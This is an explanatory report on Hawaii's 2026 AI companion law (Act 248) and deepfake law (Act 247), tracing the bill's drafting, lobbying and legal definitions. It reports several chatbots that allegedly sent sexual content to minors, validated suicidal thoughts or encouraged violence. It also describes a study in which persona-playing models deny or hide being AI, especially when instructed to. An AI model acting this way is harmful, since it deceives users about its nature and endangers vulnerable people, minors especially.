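# Hawaii's 2026 laws on AI companions and deepfakes (Acts 248 and 247)

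## What Hawaii enacted and how the bill took its final form

On July 14, 2026, Governor Josh Green of Hawaii signed two laws on artificial intelligence. Act 248 (Senate Bill 3001) regulates AI companions, which are chatbots designed to keep up something like a relationship with the user. Act 247 (House Bill 2137) lets people sue over deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of a real person's face, voice or performance.

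The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), or Act 248, places duties on the "operator", the person or company that develops an AI companion and makes it available to the public. Operators must notify users that the companion is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must always notify users whom they know, or are reasonably certain, to be under 18 ("known minors"). They need a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis hotline, text line or similar service. They may not program the companion to pose as a provider of professional mental health care. For known minors, the act also limits sexual content and techniques that keep a child chatting, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. Beginning January 1, 2028, operators must also report every year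 to the state's Department of Health.

Act 247 works through private lawsuits. A person injured by an unauthorized digital imitation can ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop), damages of up to $25,000 per piece of content, and punitive damages (an additional sum to punish the wrongdoer), according to the Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Governor Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protections* (2026). Green's office listed identity theft, fraud, election interference, cyberbullying and non-consensual pornography among the harms behind the law.

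Act 248 took effect when Green approved it. Two Senate drafts would have delayed its duties until July 1, 2027, so a company that had planned around those drafts lost nearly a year of preparation. Operators had about ten weeks to prepare after the final vote on May 6.

### Companion chatbots and their teenage users

A chatbot runs on a language model, software that composes a reply to whatever the user types. Many people use one as an assistant, for homework or email. A companion chatbot also has a persona, carries details over from one conversation to the next, and asks unprompted how the user is feeling. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, users create characters and talk with them. Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, who chairs the Senate's consumer protection committee and co-sponsored Senate Bill 3001, said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for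 children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026) that the companies earn money from engagement, so they build companions to keep users on the app for as long as possible.

Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, gave a House committee national figures on young people's use of AI on April 1, 2026. The legislature published its written testimony in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly. A third used them for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support, friendship and romance. Imua Alliance also cited a nationally representative 2025 study in which about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 used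 chatbots for mental health advice. Of those, two thirds did so at least monthly and more than 93% found the advice helpful.

Advice that respondents found helpful was not necessarily safe. The 72% figure also doesn't estimate how many teenagers Act 248 protects, because the survey predates the Act's fairly strict definition of an AI companion. Character.AI has since announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations, as The American Prospect (2026) reported, and Meta has also cut off minors' access to its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

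### The deaths, the lawsuits and a case in Hawaii

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. The public debate focuses mostly on a few deaths.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she began talking to Character.AI chatbots in 2023. Logs on her phone showed that the bots introduced sexual content uninvited and that she at first asked them to stop. She later confided in another chatbot about severe mental health problems, and died by suicide that November. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that, his parents allege, groomed him sexually. Both families settled with the company in January 2026. The American Prospect reported that Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five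 such suits. The settlements ended the cases without a finding on whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

The other two prominent cases involve general-purpose assistants. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents allege that its replies repeatedly validated his suicidal thoughts, according to Brestovansky's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). Their suit against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini. His family sued in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline multiple times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026).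 If so, Gavalas died despite receiving the kind of referral that Act 248 asks operators to provide.

The immediate prompt in Hawaii was a local case. On January 14, 2026, Keohokalole held a Senate briefing on a 12-year-old Hawaii girl's chats with Character.AI personas, which her parents had brought to him. The personas' replies were sexually suggestive and violent. The girl had registered by claiming to be an adult, according to Civil Beat's *State lawmakers want to protect Hawaiʻi kids from AI chatbots* (2026), but Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that she also told the program she was a child. An operator that looked only at the sign-up form would have missed that statement and taken her for an adult. The session-long dispute over what an operator must "know" about a user's age is about cases like hers.

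Representative Trish La Chica attended the briefing. Her House Bill 639, which would have required businesses to disclose their use of AI in commercial transactions, had failed the year before, and she told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that waiting to see what happened would be irresponsible. Speakers at the briefing recommended California's Senate Bill 243, a companion chatbot law in force since January 1, as a model. Legislators continued even though a December 2025 order by President Trump against state AI rules put about $150 million of Hawaii's federal broadband money at risk. Many other states were also considering chatbot laws, and early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

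### A section of consumer protection law

The legislature added Act 248 as a new section of chapter 481B of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which covers improper business practices. Any violation of the act counts as an "unfair or deceptive act or practice" under section 480-2, the state's general ban on such conduct in trade.

In the April 1 testimony, Radji Tolentino, an enforcement attorney at the state's Office of Consumer Protection, pointed out that section 480-2 does not require proof of intent. The bill at that point barred operators from "knowingly or intentionally" causing a service to claim that it offers professional mental health care. Tolentino asked the committee to strike those words because they would make the office's job harder, and the enacted text does not contain them. The state therefore has to show that an operator caused the claim, but not that it did so knowingly or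 intentionally.

Several duties are less strict than this and require "reasonable measures" or "reasonable efforts" to prevent a bad outcome. One harmful reply therefore does not automatically put the operator in breach. The state would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate.

The Act also creates no private right of action, meaning an individual's right to sue over a violation, and it can't be used to support such a suit under any other law. A parent who thinks an operator broke Act 248 can complain to the state, which decides whether to act.

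The legislature explains its reasons in a set of findings that precede the duties. The findings list concerns about chatbots that simulate emotion and companionship, design features that prolong engagement, minors who turn to chatbots in a crisis, and exposure to grooming or encouragement of self-harm. They don't name any of the families above. They cite one case, New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which a jury in March 2026 ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties under that state's consumer protection laws. The precedent probably appealed to the legislature because it was about to use the same kind of law.

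The legislature also found that regulation should "proactively avoid" forcing technology companies to collect data such as identity documents for age checks. Findings guide courts in interpreting unclear provisions, but they impose no duties. The operative part of Act 248 neither requires operators to ask for a driver's license nor prohibits them from doing so, and it leaves open how they are supposed to learn who is a child.

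### January to March: the Senate drafts

Keohokalole and seven other Democrats sponsored Senate Bill 3001, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. The January 23 version, also titled the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), covered any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning a program open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation. ChatGPT would fit that description. The bill did not mention AI companions. It had six exemptions, including those for voice assistants, tools on a narrow topic, and any chatbot that is a feature within another application.

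The definition contradicted itself. It expressly included systems built into a social media platform or another application, but a few lines later it exempted features within other applications. By the second Senate draft, legislators had removed the inclusion but kept the exemption.

Two Senate committees heard the bill on February 10. The Department of Education, the Department of Health and Google supported it. The only opponent was Aidgentic, a small AI automation company, which complained that local businesses would have to solve safety problems that the largest technology firms had not solved. The attorney general's office warned that banning particular statements by a chatbot could invite a free speech challenge. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), the committees accepted that concern and cut the duty to prevent statements that could make a minor believe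 the chatbot was human. The deleted passage had also covered simulated emotional dependence and romantic innuendo. The committees also changed the reminder to minors from every hour to every three hours, restricted the use of minors' data, and delayed the duties until July 1, 2027.

They also gave the whole bill an effective date of July 1, 2050, "to encourage further discussion". The date was a placeholder, so the chambers still had to agree on a real one before the bill could do anything useful.

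The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* shows that in March the Senate Judiciary Committee extended the data limits from minors to all users and tied violations specifically to section 480-2. The full Senate passed the bill 25 to 0 on March 10, according to the vote tracker PolicyRisk.

### March and April: the House drafts

The bill changed direction twice in the House. The first committee to take it up, on March 18, removed the data limits, according to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026). NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, had objected that those limits were a privacy law inside a chatbot bill and that the ban on targeted advertising would deprive smaller operators of revenue.

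A week later the House consumer protection committee toughened the bill. It deleted the list of exemptions, added limits on manipulative techniques aimed at minors, and gave the Office of Consumer Protection power to sue alongside the attorney general. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the student advocacy group Young People's Alliance, credited his side's lobbying for the stronger language. That language came partly from a rival Hawaii bill and partly from a new law in Washington State. The committee also postponed the placeholder date to July 1, 3000, according to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026).

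By the next hearing, on April 1, every interested party had requests, and that day's testimony is the best single record of who wanted what.

The Department of Education, the governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience, the state health planning agency and the State Council on Mental Health all supported the bill. Education officials wanted a law that would keep students under 18 away from companion chatbots altogether, which Act 248 does not do. The consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The attorney general's office supported the bill's purpose but noted that the bill did not define terms such as "emotional dependency" and "romantic relationship", and offered definitions.

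Google supported the bill but asked the committee to delete the new passage on manipulation of minors, replace the provision on parental tools with Google's own sentence about managing screen time and account settings, and restore the exemptions. In its letter, Google praised the bill for requiring measures against simulated romance with minors, although the passage it asked the committee to delete was the one that dealt with romantic relationships.

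Other industry groups were less supportive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. It said the definition was so broad that it could cover language apps, tutoring programs and customer service bots. It also wanted the protections to apply only to children under 13, as in the federal children's privacy law, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. The wireless carriers' association and the broadband company Charter asked for exemptions for customer service. Video game publishers did not want the rules to apply to characters in games.

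Youth advocates, by contrast, argued that the standard was too weak. Tobin said that an operator that never asks about age could always claim it lacked "reasonable certainty" that a user was a child, and so avoid every protection for minors. He proposed covering what an operator "should reasonably know" in the course of business. Briana Harmon, who grew up in Waimea on the Big Island, made the same point and linked it to the lack of a private right of action, which leaves families with no claim of their own.

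The House Judiciary committee adopted the attorney general's definitions, according to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), and kept the limits on manipulation. The House passed this version in April.

### The rival bill

Tobin and Harmon preferred House Bill 1782, which dealt only with minors. It differed from Senate Bill 3001 on the two points they cared about most. It would have required providers to use age assurance, meaning any reasonable method of checking or estimating a user's age, if their service posed a material risk of harm to minors. It would also have given families a private right of action.

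House Bill 1782 had wide support. Several of the same agencies endorsed it in a second file of testimony, dated April 2, which opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). They used nearly the same words as they had for Senate Bill 3001 a day earlier. Catholic Charities Hawaiʻi and the education group HawaiiKidsCAN also endorsed the bill. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI in many states, drew on his years as a product manager at Microsoft and Amazon. He wrote that legal liability weighs heavily when a company decides whether to build a feature, and that a right to sue helps employees who want the safer choice win the argument. Hawaii's retailers supported the bill's aim but worried that it would cover chat tools that answer questions about store hours.

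House Bill 1782 died on May 8, 2026, according to the legislative tracker Ungovr, two days after Senate Bill 3001 passed. Some of the House bill's language probably ended up in Act 248. The act's opening findings closely follow those of Senate Bill 2788, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), which had the same title as House Bill 1782.

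### The conference committee

When Hawaii's two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a joint conference committee writes a common text, and each chamber then votes on it. The committee for Senate Bill 3001 had three members from each chamber, with Keohokalole chairing for the Senate. It substantially rewrote the bill, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists 17 changes.

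The largest change was to what the law covers. The committee replaced "conversational artificial intelligence service" with "AI companion." The earlier version covered products that primarily simulated human conversation. Under the new definition, the operator must have designed the product to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The product must also remember past interactions and preferences to personalize later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. This change also ended the dispute over exemptions. A phone company's billing bot, for example, no longer needs one because it doesn't meet the new definition. But the definition may also exclude general-purpose assistants, the kind Raine and Gavalas used.

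The committee added some duties and removed others. It restored the hourly reminder for known minors, added a duty concerning encouragement of violence, and barred replies that discourage a known minor from leaving a chat. It also made the law effective immediately. But it deleted the House's limits on manipulative techniques and simulated relationships, along with the definitions that the attorney general's office had supplied a few weeks earlier. Limits on simulated romance with minors had been removed in February and restored in March before the committee removed them for good. The committee also deleted the separate enforcement clause, which set a penalty of $1,000 per violation and a cap of $1 million per operator, leaving enforcement to section 480-2. The committee gave no reasons for these choices in its report.

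Both chambers passed the result on May 6.

### The charge of an industry template

While the bill was still in the House, reporters began asking who had written it. In March, Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, published *Six states, one playbook*, which compared Senate Bill 3001 with bills in Colorado, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a recent Oregon law and departed from it in similar ways. Five exempted chatbots built into another service. All six limited who could sue and worded their protections for minors so that a company might avoid them if no user had told it their age. Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called this a familiar method in which lobbyists supply the full text of a bill and proxy groups make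 it appear to have local support. In September, NPR reported that the industry had been heavily involved in drafting many state chatbot bills and that some of the enacted ones exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions, but Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, did. He said he had seen no model bill and that Google was simply consistent in what it asked of legislators on each provision. He also disputed that the Hawaii text favored industry, arguing that its rules on minors could push companies into age verification and intrusive data collection.

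States copy each other openly, so similar wording does not settle the matter. Speakers at the January briefing told Hawaii's legislators to look at California's law, NPR itself describes Hawaii's bill as largely modeled on it, and the Senate committees wrote in February that they wanted parity with other states. But copying from Oregon cannot explain a shared set of departures from Oregon's wording.

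The final Act matches much of what Google publicly requested in April. The conference committee deleted the limits on manipulation, as Google had asked, though this may have been because the attorney general's office had raised both the free speech problem and the vagueness of the terms. The Act's sentence on parental tools, about managing "screen time and account settings", is almost word for word the one Google proposed. The exemptions did not return, but the new definition may help Google more than they would have. The Act also includes the hourly reminder, the rule against discouraging a child from leaving and the immediate start, none of which Google had requested. The legislative record does not settle whether Google also supplied the January draft.

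## Deciding whether a product is an AI companion under the Act

A company whose product falls outside the definition of an AI companion owes nothing under Act 248, however badly the product behaves, though other laws may still apply. The definition that the Hawaii State Legislature enacted is one long sentence, which works as a test in three steps:

1. The product uses artificial intelligence, generative AI or algorithms that recognize emotion.
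2. Its developer designed it to simulate a sustained relationship with the user, either human or human-like.
3. It does so by remembering past sessions and preferences, by asking emotional questions that the user did not invite, and by keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters.

The requirement to use AI will rarely determine whether a product is an AI companion. The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Any chatbot built on a language model meets this definition, but a doll that plays recorded phrases probably does not.

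The sentence matches New York's law on AI companions word for word, except that the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) has "and/or" where Hawaii has "or". But New York also added exclusions and explanations that Hawaii left out, and some of the hard cases depend on them.

### Whether a product needs all three features

The word "and" joins the three features, so on an ordinary reading a product needs all of them. A chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their divorces but never asks unprompted emotional questions is not an AI companion.

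An odd Hawaii rule complicates this. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *"Or", "and"*, a provision dating to 1869, each of those two words "has the meaning of the other or of both." According to the case notes printed with it, the court read "and" as joining conditions in one case, put "and" in place of "or" in a law on public accountants in another, and found in a third that the word "and" is not necessarily decisive. A 2013 bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Construction of Laws* (2013), would have given both words their dictionary meanings, but the rule is still in the code.

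The state could therefore argue that one feature is enough, but it would probably lose. The definition presents the three features together as the means by which a product simulates a relationship, and the conference committee had just rejected a much broader definition. Even if the argument succeeded, the product would still have to simulate a relationship, so a shopping site that remembers a customer's shoe size would not be covered.

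Emotional questions will probably be the criterion operators dispute most. The Act covers "unprompted or unsolicited" questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user typed. A chatbot that messages a user at night to ask whether she is lonely clearly meets that description. One that helps her with algebra and then asks how she is coping since her breakup probably does too. The answer is less clear when a user says she is sad and the chatbot asks why, because she raised the subject. The Act also doesn't specify how often a product must ask such questions to meet this criterion.

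This feature is also the easiest to remove. A developer can instruct a model not to ask about feelings unless the user brings them up, and if the instruction works, the product no longer meets the definition and its users lose every protection in the Act. New York may soon give companies a reason to do this, because a later State Senate bill would bar companions from asking minors unprompted emotional questions. The law firm Fox Rothschild reported that the bill had passed both houses and was on its way to the governor. A company that switched those questions off for all minors could argue that the version Hawaii's teenagers use is no longer an AI companion under Hawaii's Act. Hawaii's best reply is that the Act defines a "system", and the system as a whole still has the feature.

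### What "designed to" requires, and how the state could prove it

Whether a product is an AI companion under the Act depends on what it is for, and its effect on people is at most a clue to that purpose. In testimony to a House committee on March 24, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition cited OpenAI figures showing that about 1.2 million users, or 0.15%, had shown signs of heightened emotional attachment to its chatbot (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). Those people may need protection as much as anyone on a companion app, but their attachment alone doesn't make the chatbot an AI companion.

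This makes purpose relevant in a law that otherwise mostly avoids it. The state need not prove an intent to deceive, but it must prove what the developer designed the product to do. The Act doesn't specify whether that means what the developer had in mind or what a reasonable observer would conclude from the product's features. The second reading seems better, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act by denying in its terms of service that the product is a companion. But if the three features were always enough, the words about simulating a relationship would add nothing, so the state should expect to need some further evidence of a simulated relationship.

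Useful evidence would include the standing instructions a company gives its model (for example, to act as a devoted girlfriend and never break character), the behavior the company rewarded in training, product plans, targets for time spent in the app, and results from internal tests. The company holds most of this evidence, but its advertising is public. If it advertises an app as a friend who is always there, the app will be hard to defend as a productivity tool.

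Legislators could have used a wider phrase. A resident who testified on April 1 quoted a definition, apparently from House Bill 1782, that covered services "designed, marketed, or optimized" for ongoing social or emotional interaction. Under that wording, marketing or optimizing a service for such interaction would have been enough to bring it under the law. Omitting "optimized" is more serious than omitting "marketed," because a company that tunes an assistant on user approval may end up with something that behaves like an affectionate friend, although nobody planned it. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance made a similar point in March about the limits on manipulation then under discussion. He wrote that a developer may make a chatbot excessively friendly only to be helpful, and a child can still become dependent on it. He wanted the bill to cover techniques that "would reasonably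 foster" dependency, whatever their designers had intended.

In the Act's statement of purpose, the legislature refers to unsafe design practices in "conversational and companion-style" systems. This gives the state some support for reading the definition of an AI companion broadly, but a purpose clause can't replace a definition, and the committee removed "conversational artificial intelligence service" from the operative text.

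### Five products

The Act clearly covers a dedicated companion app, where the company gives the chatbot a name and a personality, stores what the user tells it, and has it ask about the user's day and feelings. Coverage is somewhat uncertain for services such as Character.AI, where users write the characters and some of those characters are tutors or historical figures. The word "system" suggests that the service should be judged as a whole, though a company might want a court to judge each character separately.

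The general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is the hardest of the five to classify and affects the most people. An assistant that recalls earlier chats has the memory feature, and many users supply the personal dialogue. Whether it asks emotional questions depends on the model and its instructions, and an update can change this. The state would have the most difficulty proving purpose, because the company will reply that it built a tool for work and information. Google has already said something similar, telling the House judiciary committee in April that it had developed Gemini to help prevent "the simulation of human-like relationships". That statement came in a list of protections for users under 18, so it is weaker evidence about the adult product.

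An ordinary assistant is probably outside the Act, but the question is open. The law firm Manatt, in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, calls New York's nearly identical definition broad. New York also excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which its legislators would hardly have needed to do if the definition could never cover an assistant. Hawaii has no such exclusion. A company that adds a flirtatious persona or a "companion mode" to its assistant may bring at least that part of the product under the Act.

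A customer service bot is clearly not an AI companion under the Act. It may remember a customer's last three calls and apologize for their frustration, but the company doesn't build it to simulate a relationship, and a billing dispute is barely a personal matter. The answer would change only if the company turned the bot into a brand mascot that chats with customers about their lives.

Some talking toys are AI companions under the Act. The House draft covered a "software application, web interface, or computer program", but the Act covers a "system", which also describes a stuffed bear with a microphone. The bear meets the test if it remembers a girl's name and what she likes, asks whether she is sad, and talks with her about her friends, and if the manufacturer built it to be her friend. A toy that only answers trivia questions does not meet the test.

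Whether a game character is an AI companion also depends on its design, though most probably are not. A character with a fixed script has no real dialogue with the player. One that runs on a language model may remember everything the player has done, but events in the game, such as burning down a village, are not matters personal to the player. A character that courts the player, asks about her real day at work and returns to the subject a week later is hard to distinguish from a companion app. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that Hawaii is the only one of the 12 states with no exception for business bots or for narrow functions such as a limited video game feature. A publisher in Hawaii therefore has to argue that its character falls outside the definition itself.

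### The exemptions that Hawaii dropped

Hawaii's bill did have exemptions for most of its life. The Hawaii State Legislature's second Senate draft had six. They covered:

- products for developers or researchers
- features inside another application
- services on a "narrow and discrete topic"
- products for commercial use by businesses
- voice-activated assistants on consumer devices
- systems that a business uses only internally

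The House economic development committee then amended the definition, according to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature. Its version, H.D. 1 (published by the Legislature), added a seventh exemption, for customer service bots.

At the March 24 hearing, Jaisimha and Tobin objected to the exemption for features inside another application. Jaisimha said it would exempt Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Tobin cited Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, writing that Snapchat pins it to the top of every teenager's chat list, that it remembers conversations, and that "kids treat it like a friend." Snapchat could have said that My AI was merely a feature of a social media app. The Hawaii House Committee on Consumer Protection & Commerce responded by deleting the whole list of exemptions, according to its *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (2026). The list included customer service bots and internal office tools,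 which neither advocate had argued against exempting.

A week later, industry asked for the exemptions back. Charter wanted only four, for narrow topics, commercial products, internal tools and customer service. Google wanted all seven. CCIA and CTIA, the wireless carriers' association, also asked for all seven, but they broadened the exemption for device assistants. In H.D. 1, it covered only voice assistants. Their version also covered assistants that people use by typing, which might have exempted a text chatbot built into a phone. CCIA's *SB 3001* (2026) nevertheless presented its list as a return to the "more precise definition" in H.D. 1.

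While the exemptions were still in the bill, NetChoice complained that the phrase "a narrow and discrete topic" gave companies no workable standard. A companion that talks only about dating might have qualified for an exemption.

The House judiciary committee did not restore the list of exemptions. The conference committee's narrower definition gave the carriers what they wanted on customer service, but it may have gone further than they requested on general assistants, since CTIA's letter listed "general-purpose conversational AI services" among the products with documented risks. The lack of exemptions still matters for products such as Snapchat's My AI, which the old list could have kept outside the law even if it met every part of the new definition. Whether the Act covers My AI now depends on how it works, including whether it asks emotional questions, which Tobin's testimony doesn't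 address.

The conference committee adopted New York's definition without its three exclusions, which would have restored part of what industry wanted. They cover customer service systems, systems that a business uses only internally, and systems for efficiency, research and technical help. The committee also left out New York's explanation that human relationships include intimate, romantic and platonic interactions and companionship.

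That missing explanation matters for products that imitate a coach or a teacher. A wellness app might ask a user each morning how she feels, remember her answers, and follow up on the job she lost in May. Such an app has all three features. The Act leaves the courts to decide whether a coach's daily check-ins amount to a "human-like relationship."

### Who counts as the operator

The Act places its duties on the operator, defined as a person who "develops and makes available" an AI companion. The House draft defined the operator as anyone who "develops or makes available" a service to the public.

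A small company might build a companion app on a language model it rents from a large AI developer. The small company is the operator under either wording because it develops the companion and offers it to the public. The large developer is not an operator because it made only the model, and the Act separately protects model developers from liability for violations by a companion that a third party built. The small company therefore bears all of the duties, even though it may have little control over how the model was trained. The protection does not apply if the large developer releases its own companion, because no third party built it.

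The change of wording matters when two companies split the work. Suppose a radio station hires a software studio to build a chatbot version of its morning host and puts the chatbot on its website. The studio developed the companion, and the station made it available. On a literal reading of the Act, neither company is an operator, so nobody owes the listeners anything under it. The same problem arises when a toy maker buys finished companion software from a supplier and sells it inside a doll.

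The state could respond that the station "developed" the chatbot by commissioning it, or invoke the rule that "and" may mean "or". The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report also supports the state's position, because its list of 17 changes doesn't mention the new "and". The list ends with "technical, nonsubstantive amendments", and if the new "and" was one of those, the committee did not mean to exempt anyone from the Act.

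The Act's treatment of app stores and search engines supports the same reading. A store or search engine that "merely provides access" to a companion is not an operator on that basis alone. The House draft needed this sentence because an app store does make apps available. If an operator must also develop the companion, the sentence is nearly pointless, because a store that merely provides access has developed nothing. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect, though the sentence may just be left over from earlier drafts. It covers a company only in its role as a store or search engine, so running an app store would not protect Google if Gemini were a companion.

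Companies would answer that the legislature changed the word and that "and" has a plain meaning. Both sides would also face some awkwardness. A company that wants the three features read strictly will want "operator" read strictly too. The state would have to explain why "and" means "and" in one definition and "or" in another a few lines later. The rule on the two words permits different readings, but justifying them still wouldn't be easy.

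Clearer wording existed in two other texts, and either version would have covered the radio station. House Bill 1782, in a draft published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), applied to anyone who "develops, deploys, or operates" a service available to Hawaii residents. New York's law covers a business that "operates for or provides" a companion to a user, along with its affiliates and subsidiaries.

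### Visitors who are not logged in

Act 248 defines a user as someone who "has or generates an account or profile" to use an AI companion, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The drafts had applied this definition to both "account holder" and "user", but the conference committee deleted "account holder" and kept the definition for "user". New York's definition covers anyone who uses a companion for personal use within the state, with or without an account.

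In March, Transformer reported that advocates were concerned companies could avoid the child-specific rules for unregistered people on free services. The final text leaves some of that gap, because a 13-year-old who opens a companion site as a guest may not be a "user", and every protection for minors depends on the operator knowing that a user is a minor. The crisis protocol also applies to prompts from users. The general notice that a companion is AI does cover guests, because it depends on what "a reasonable person interacting" with the companion would believe. The rule against programming a companion to pose as a provider of professional mental health care also covers guests.

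A service without accounts may still be an AI companion under the Act. A company could argue that such a service has no users, and therefore no companion, because the definition of an AI companion refers to a relationship "with a user". But the Act doesn't define "profile", and a product must already store information about a person's past sessions to meet the definition. When that information is linked to a phone or browser, it can reasonably be called a profile, and the word "generates" suggests that a person can create one simply by using the product. On that reading, the gap is guest access that keeps no memory between visits.

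It is harder to tell who the user is when people share an account. For example, a father might set up a talking bear for his daughter through an app on his phone, using his own account. If the app stores a profile under her name, she probably "has" a profile and is a user. If it stores everything under his name, the manufacturer can argue that its only user is an adult and that it owes the child none of the Act's protections for minors.

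## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Act 248 requires operators of AI companions to tell users that the companion is a machine if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Operators must tell known minors whether or not that condition is met.

Both notices must be clear and conspicuous. For minors, operators can either show a label throughout the conversation (a "persistent visible disclaimer") or send timed messages, one at the beginning of each session and then at least one per hour in a continuous interaction. Each hourly message must remind the user to take a break and remind them that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human.

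Operators therefore never have to give adults break reminders, and they don't have to give them to children either if they show the children a permanent label. Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* overstated the law when it reported that operators must "encourage breaks during long conversations." A release from the Hawaii House Democrats omitted the reasonable person condition and described disclosure as required for users generally.

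The House draft, the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD3* (2026), required a disclosure every three hours only for minors, and it let operators use the label instead. The conference committee shortened the interval to one hour for known minors, but operators can still avoid the hourly message by using the label. The Legislature's conference report could also mislead readers, because it describes the change as replacing a disclosure to "a user" every three hours with an hourly one for known minors. Three hours remains the most common interval in other states, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rival House Bill 1782, the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 HD3* (2026), also used a three-hour interval and would have required a notice to minors at the start of every session.

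### When an operator must notify adults

Because the test refers to a reasonable person, an operator doesn't breach the duty merely because one confused user believed the companion was human. The setting probably matters too. Someone who downloads an app that advertises AI girlfriends, and then designs one from a menu, knows that it is a machine, so the operator could argue that it owes her no notice. The duty is more likely to apply when a companion reaches people through a channel they associate with humans, such as text messages, phone calls or a dating site.

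The Act doesn't specify when the notice must appear or whether the operator has to repeat it. One notice at the outset will often be enough. But suppose a persona claims, months later, to be a real woman in Hilo. That might mislead even a reasonable person who saw the notice on the first day, and the duty would arguably arise again. (A separate rule covers claims to be human during a crisis.)

Chatbots playing a persona make such claims fairly readily. In *Disclosure By Design*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models "are you an AI?" in 20 different ways. With ordinary assistant instructions, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When told to play a 20-year-old woman named Jane, most disclosed it less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade them to admit it, every model's rate fell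 below 1.5%. Adding a line that told the models always to disclose when asked still left the rate under 25%.

Each test was a single question in English, and the models are older than today's best, so current rates may differ. But companions run on personas, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the model to give the notice in its own words. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build models that answer truthfully whenever a user directly asks whether they are AI, but Act 248 imposes no general duty to do so.

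The AI companion law also leaves "clear and conspicuous" undefined. Gausen and colleagues reproduced the labels on Character.AI and Anthropic's Claude from January 2026 and pointed out the small type. They suggested that companies may choose unobtrusive labels to keep users immersed while technically meeting transparency rules. In Hawaii, a faint gray line at the edge of the screen might count as persistent and visible, but the state could still argue that it doesn't disclose anything "clearly and conspicuously."

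The general notice must convey both that the companion is AI and that it isn't human, while a label for minors only has to convey that the user is interacting with AI. A label such as "AI, not a person" would meet both requirements.

### A 15-year-old's afternoon

Suppose a 15-year-old chats with an AI companion from 4:00 to 6:30 p.m. without stopping, and the operator knows her age. If the operator uses a label, it stays on her screen the whole time and nothing interrupts her.

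If it uses timed messages, she gets a notice at 4:00, a break reminder by 5:00 and another by 6:00. The next would be due at 7:00, after she has left. She can ignore both reminders, because the Act doesn't require the operator to pause the chat. Under the House draft's three-hour interval, which the committee shortened, she would have seen only the opening notice.

An operator might read "at least once per hour" as one reminder in each clock hour, and send reminders at 4:05 and 5:55. That leaves nearly two hours between them, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. Sending reminders no more than 60 minutes apart avoids this problem.

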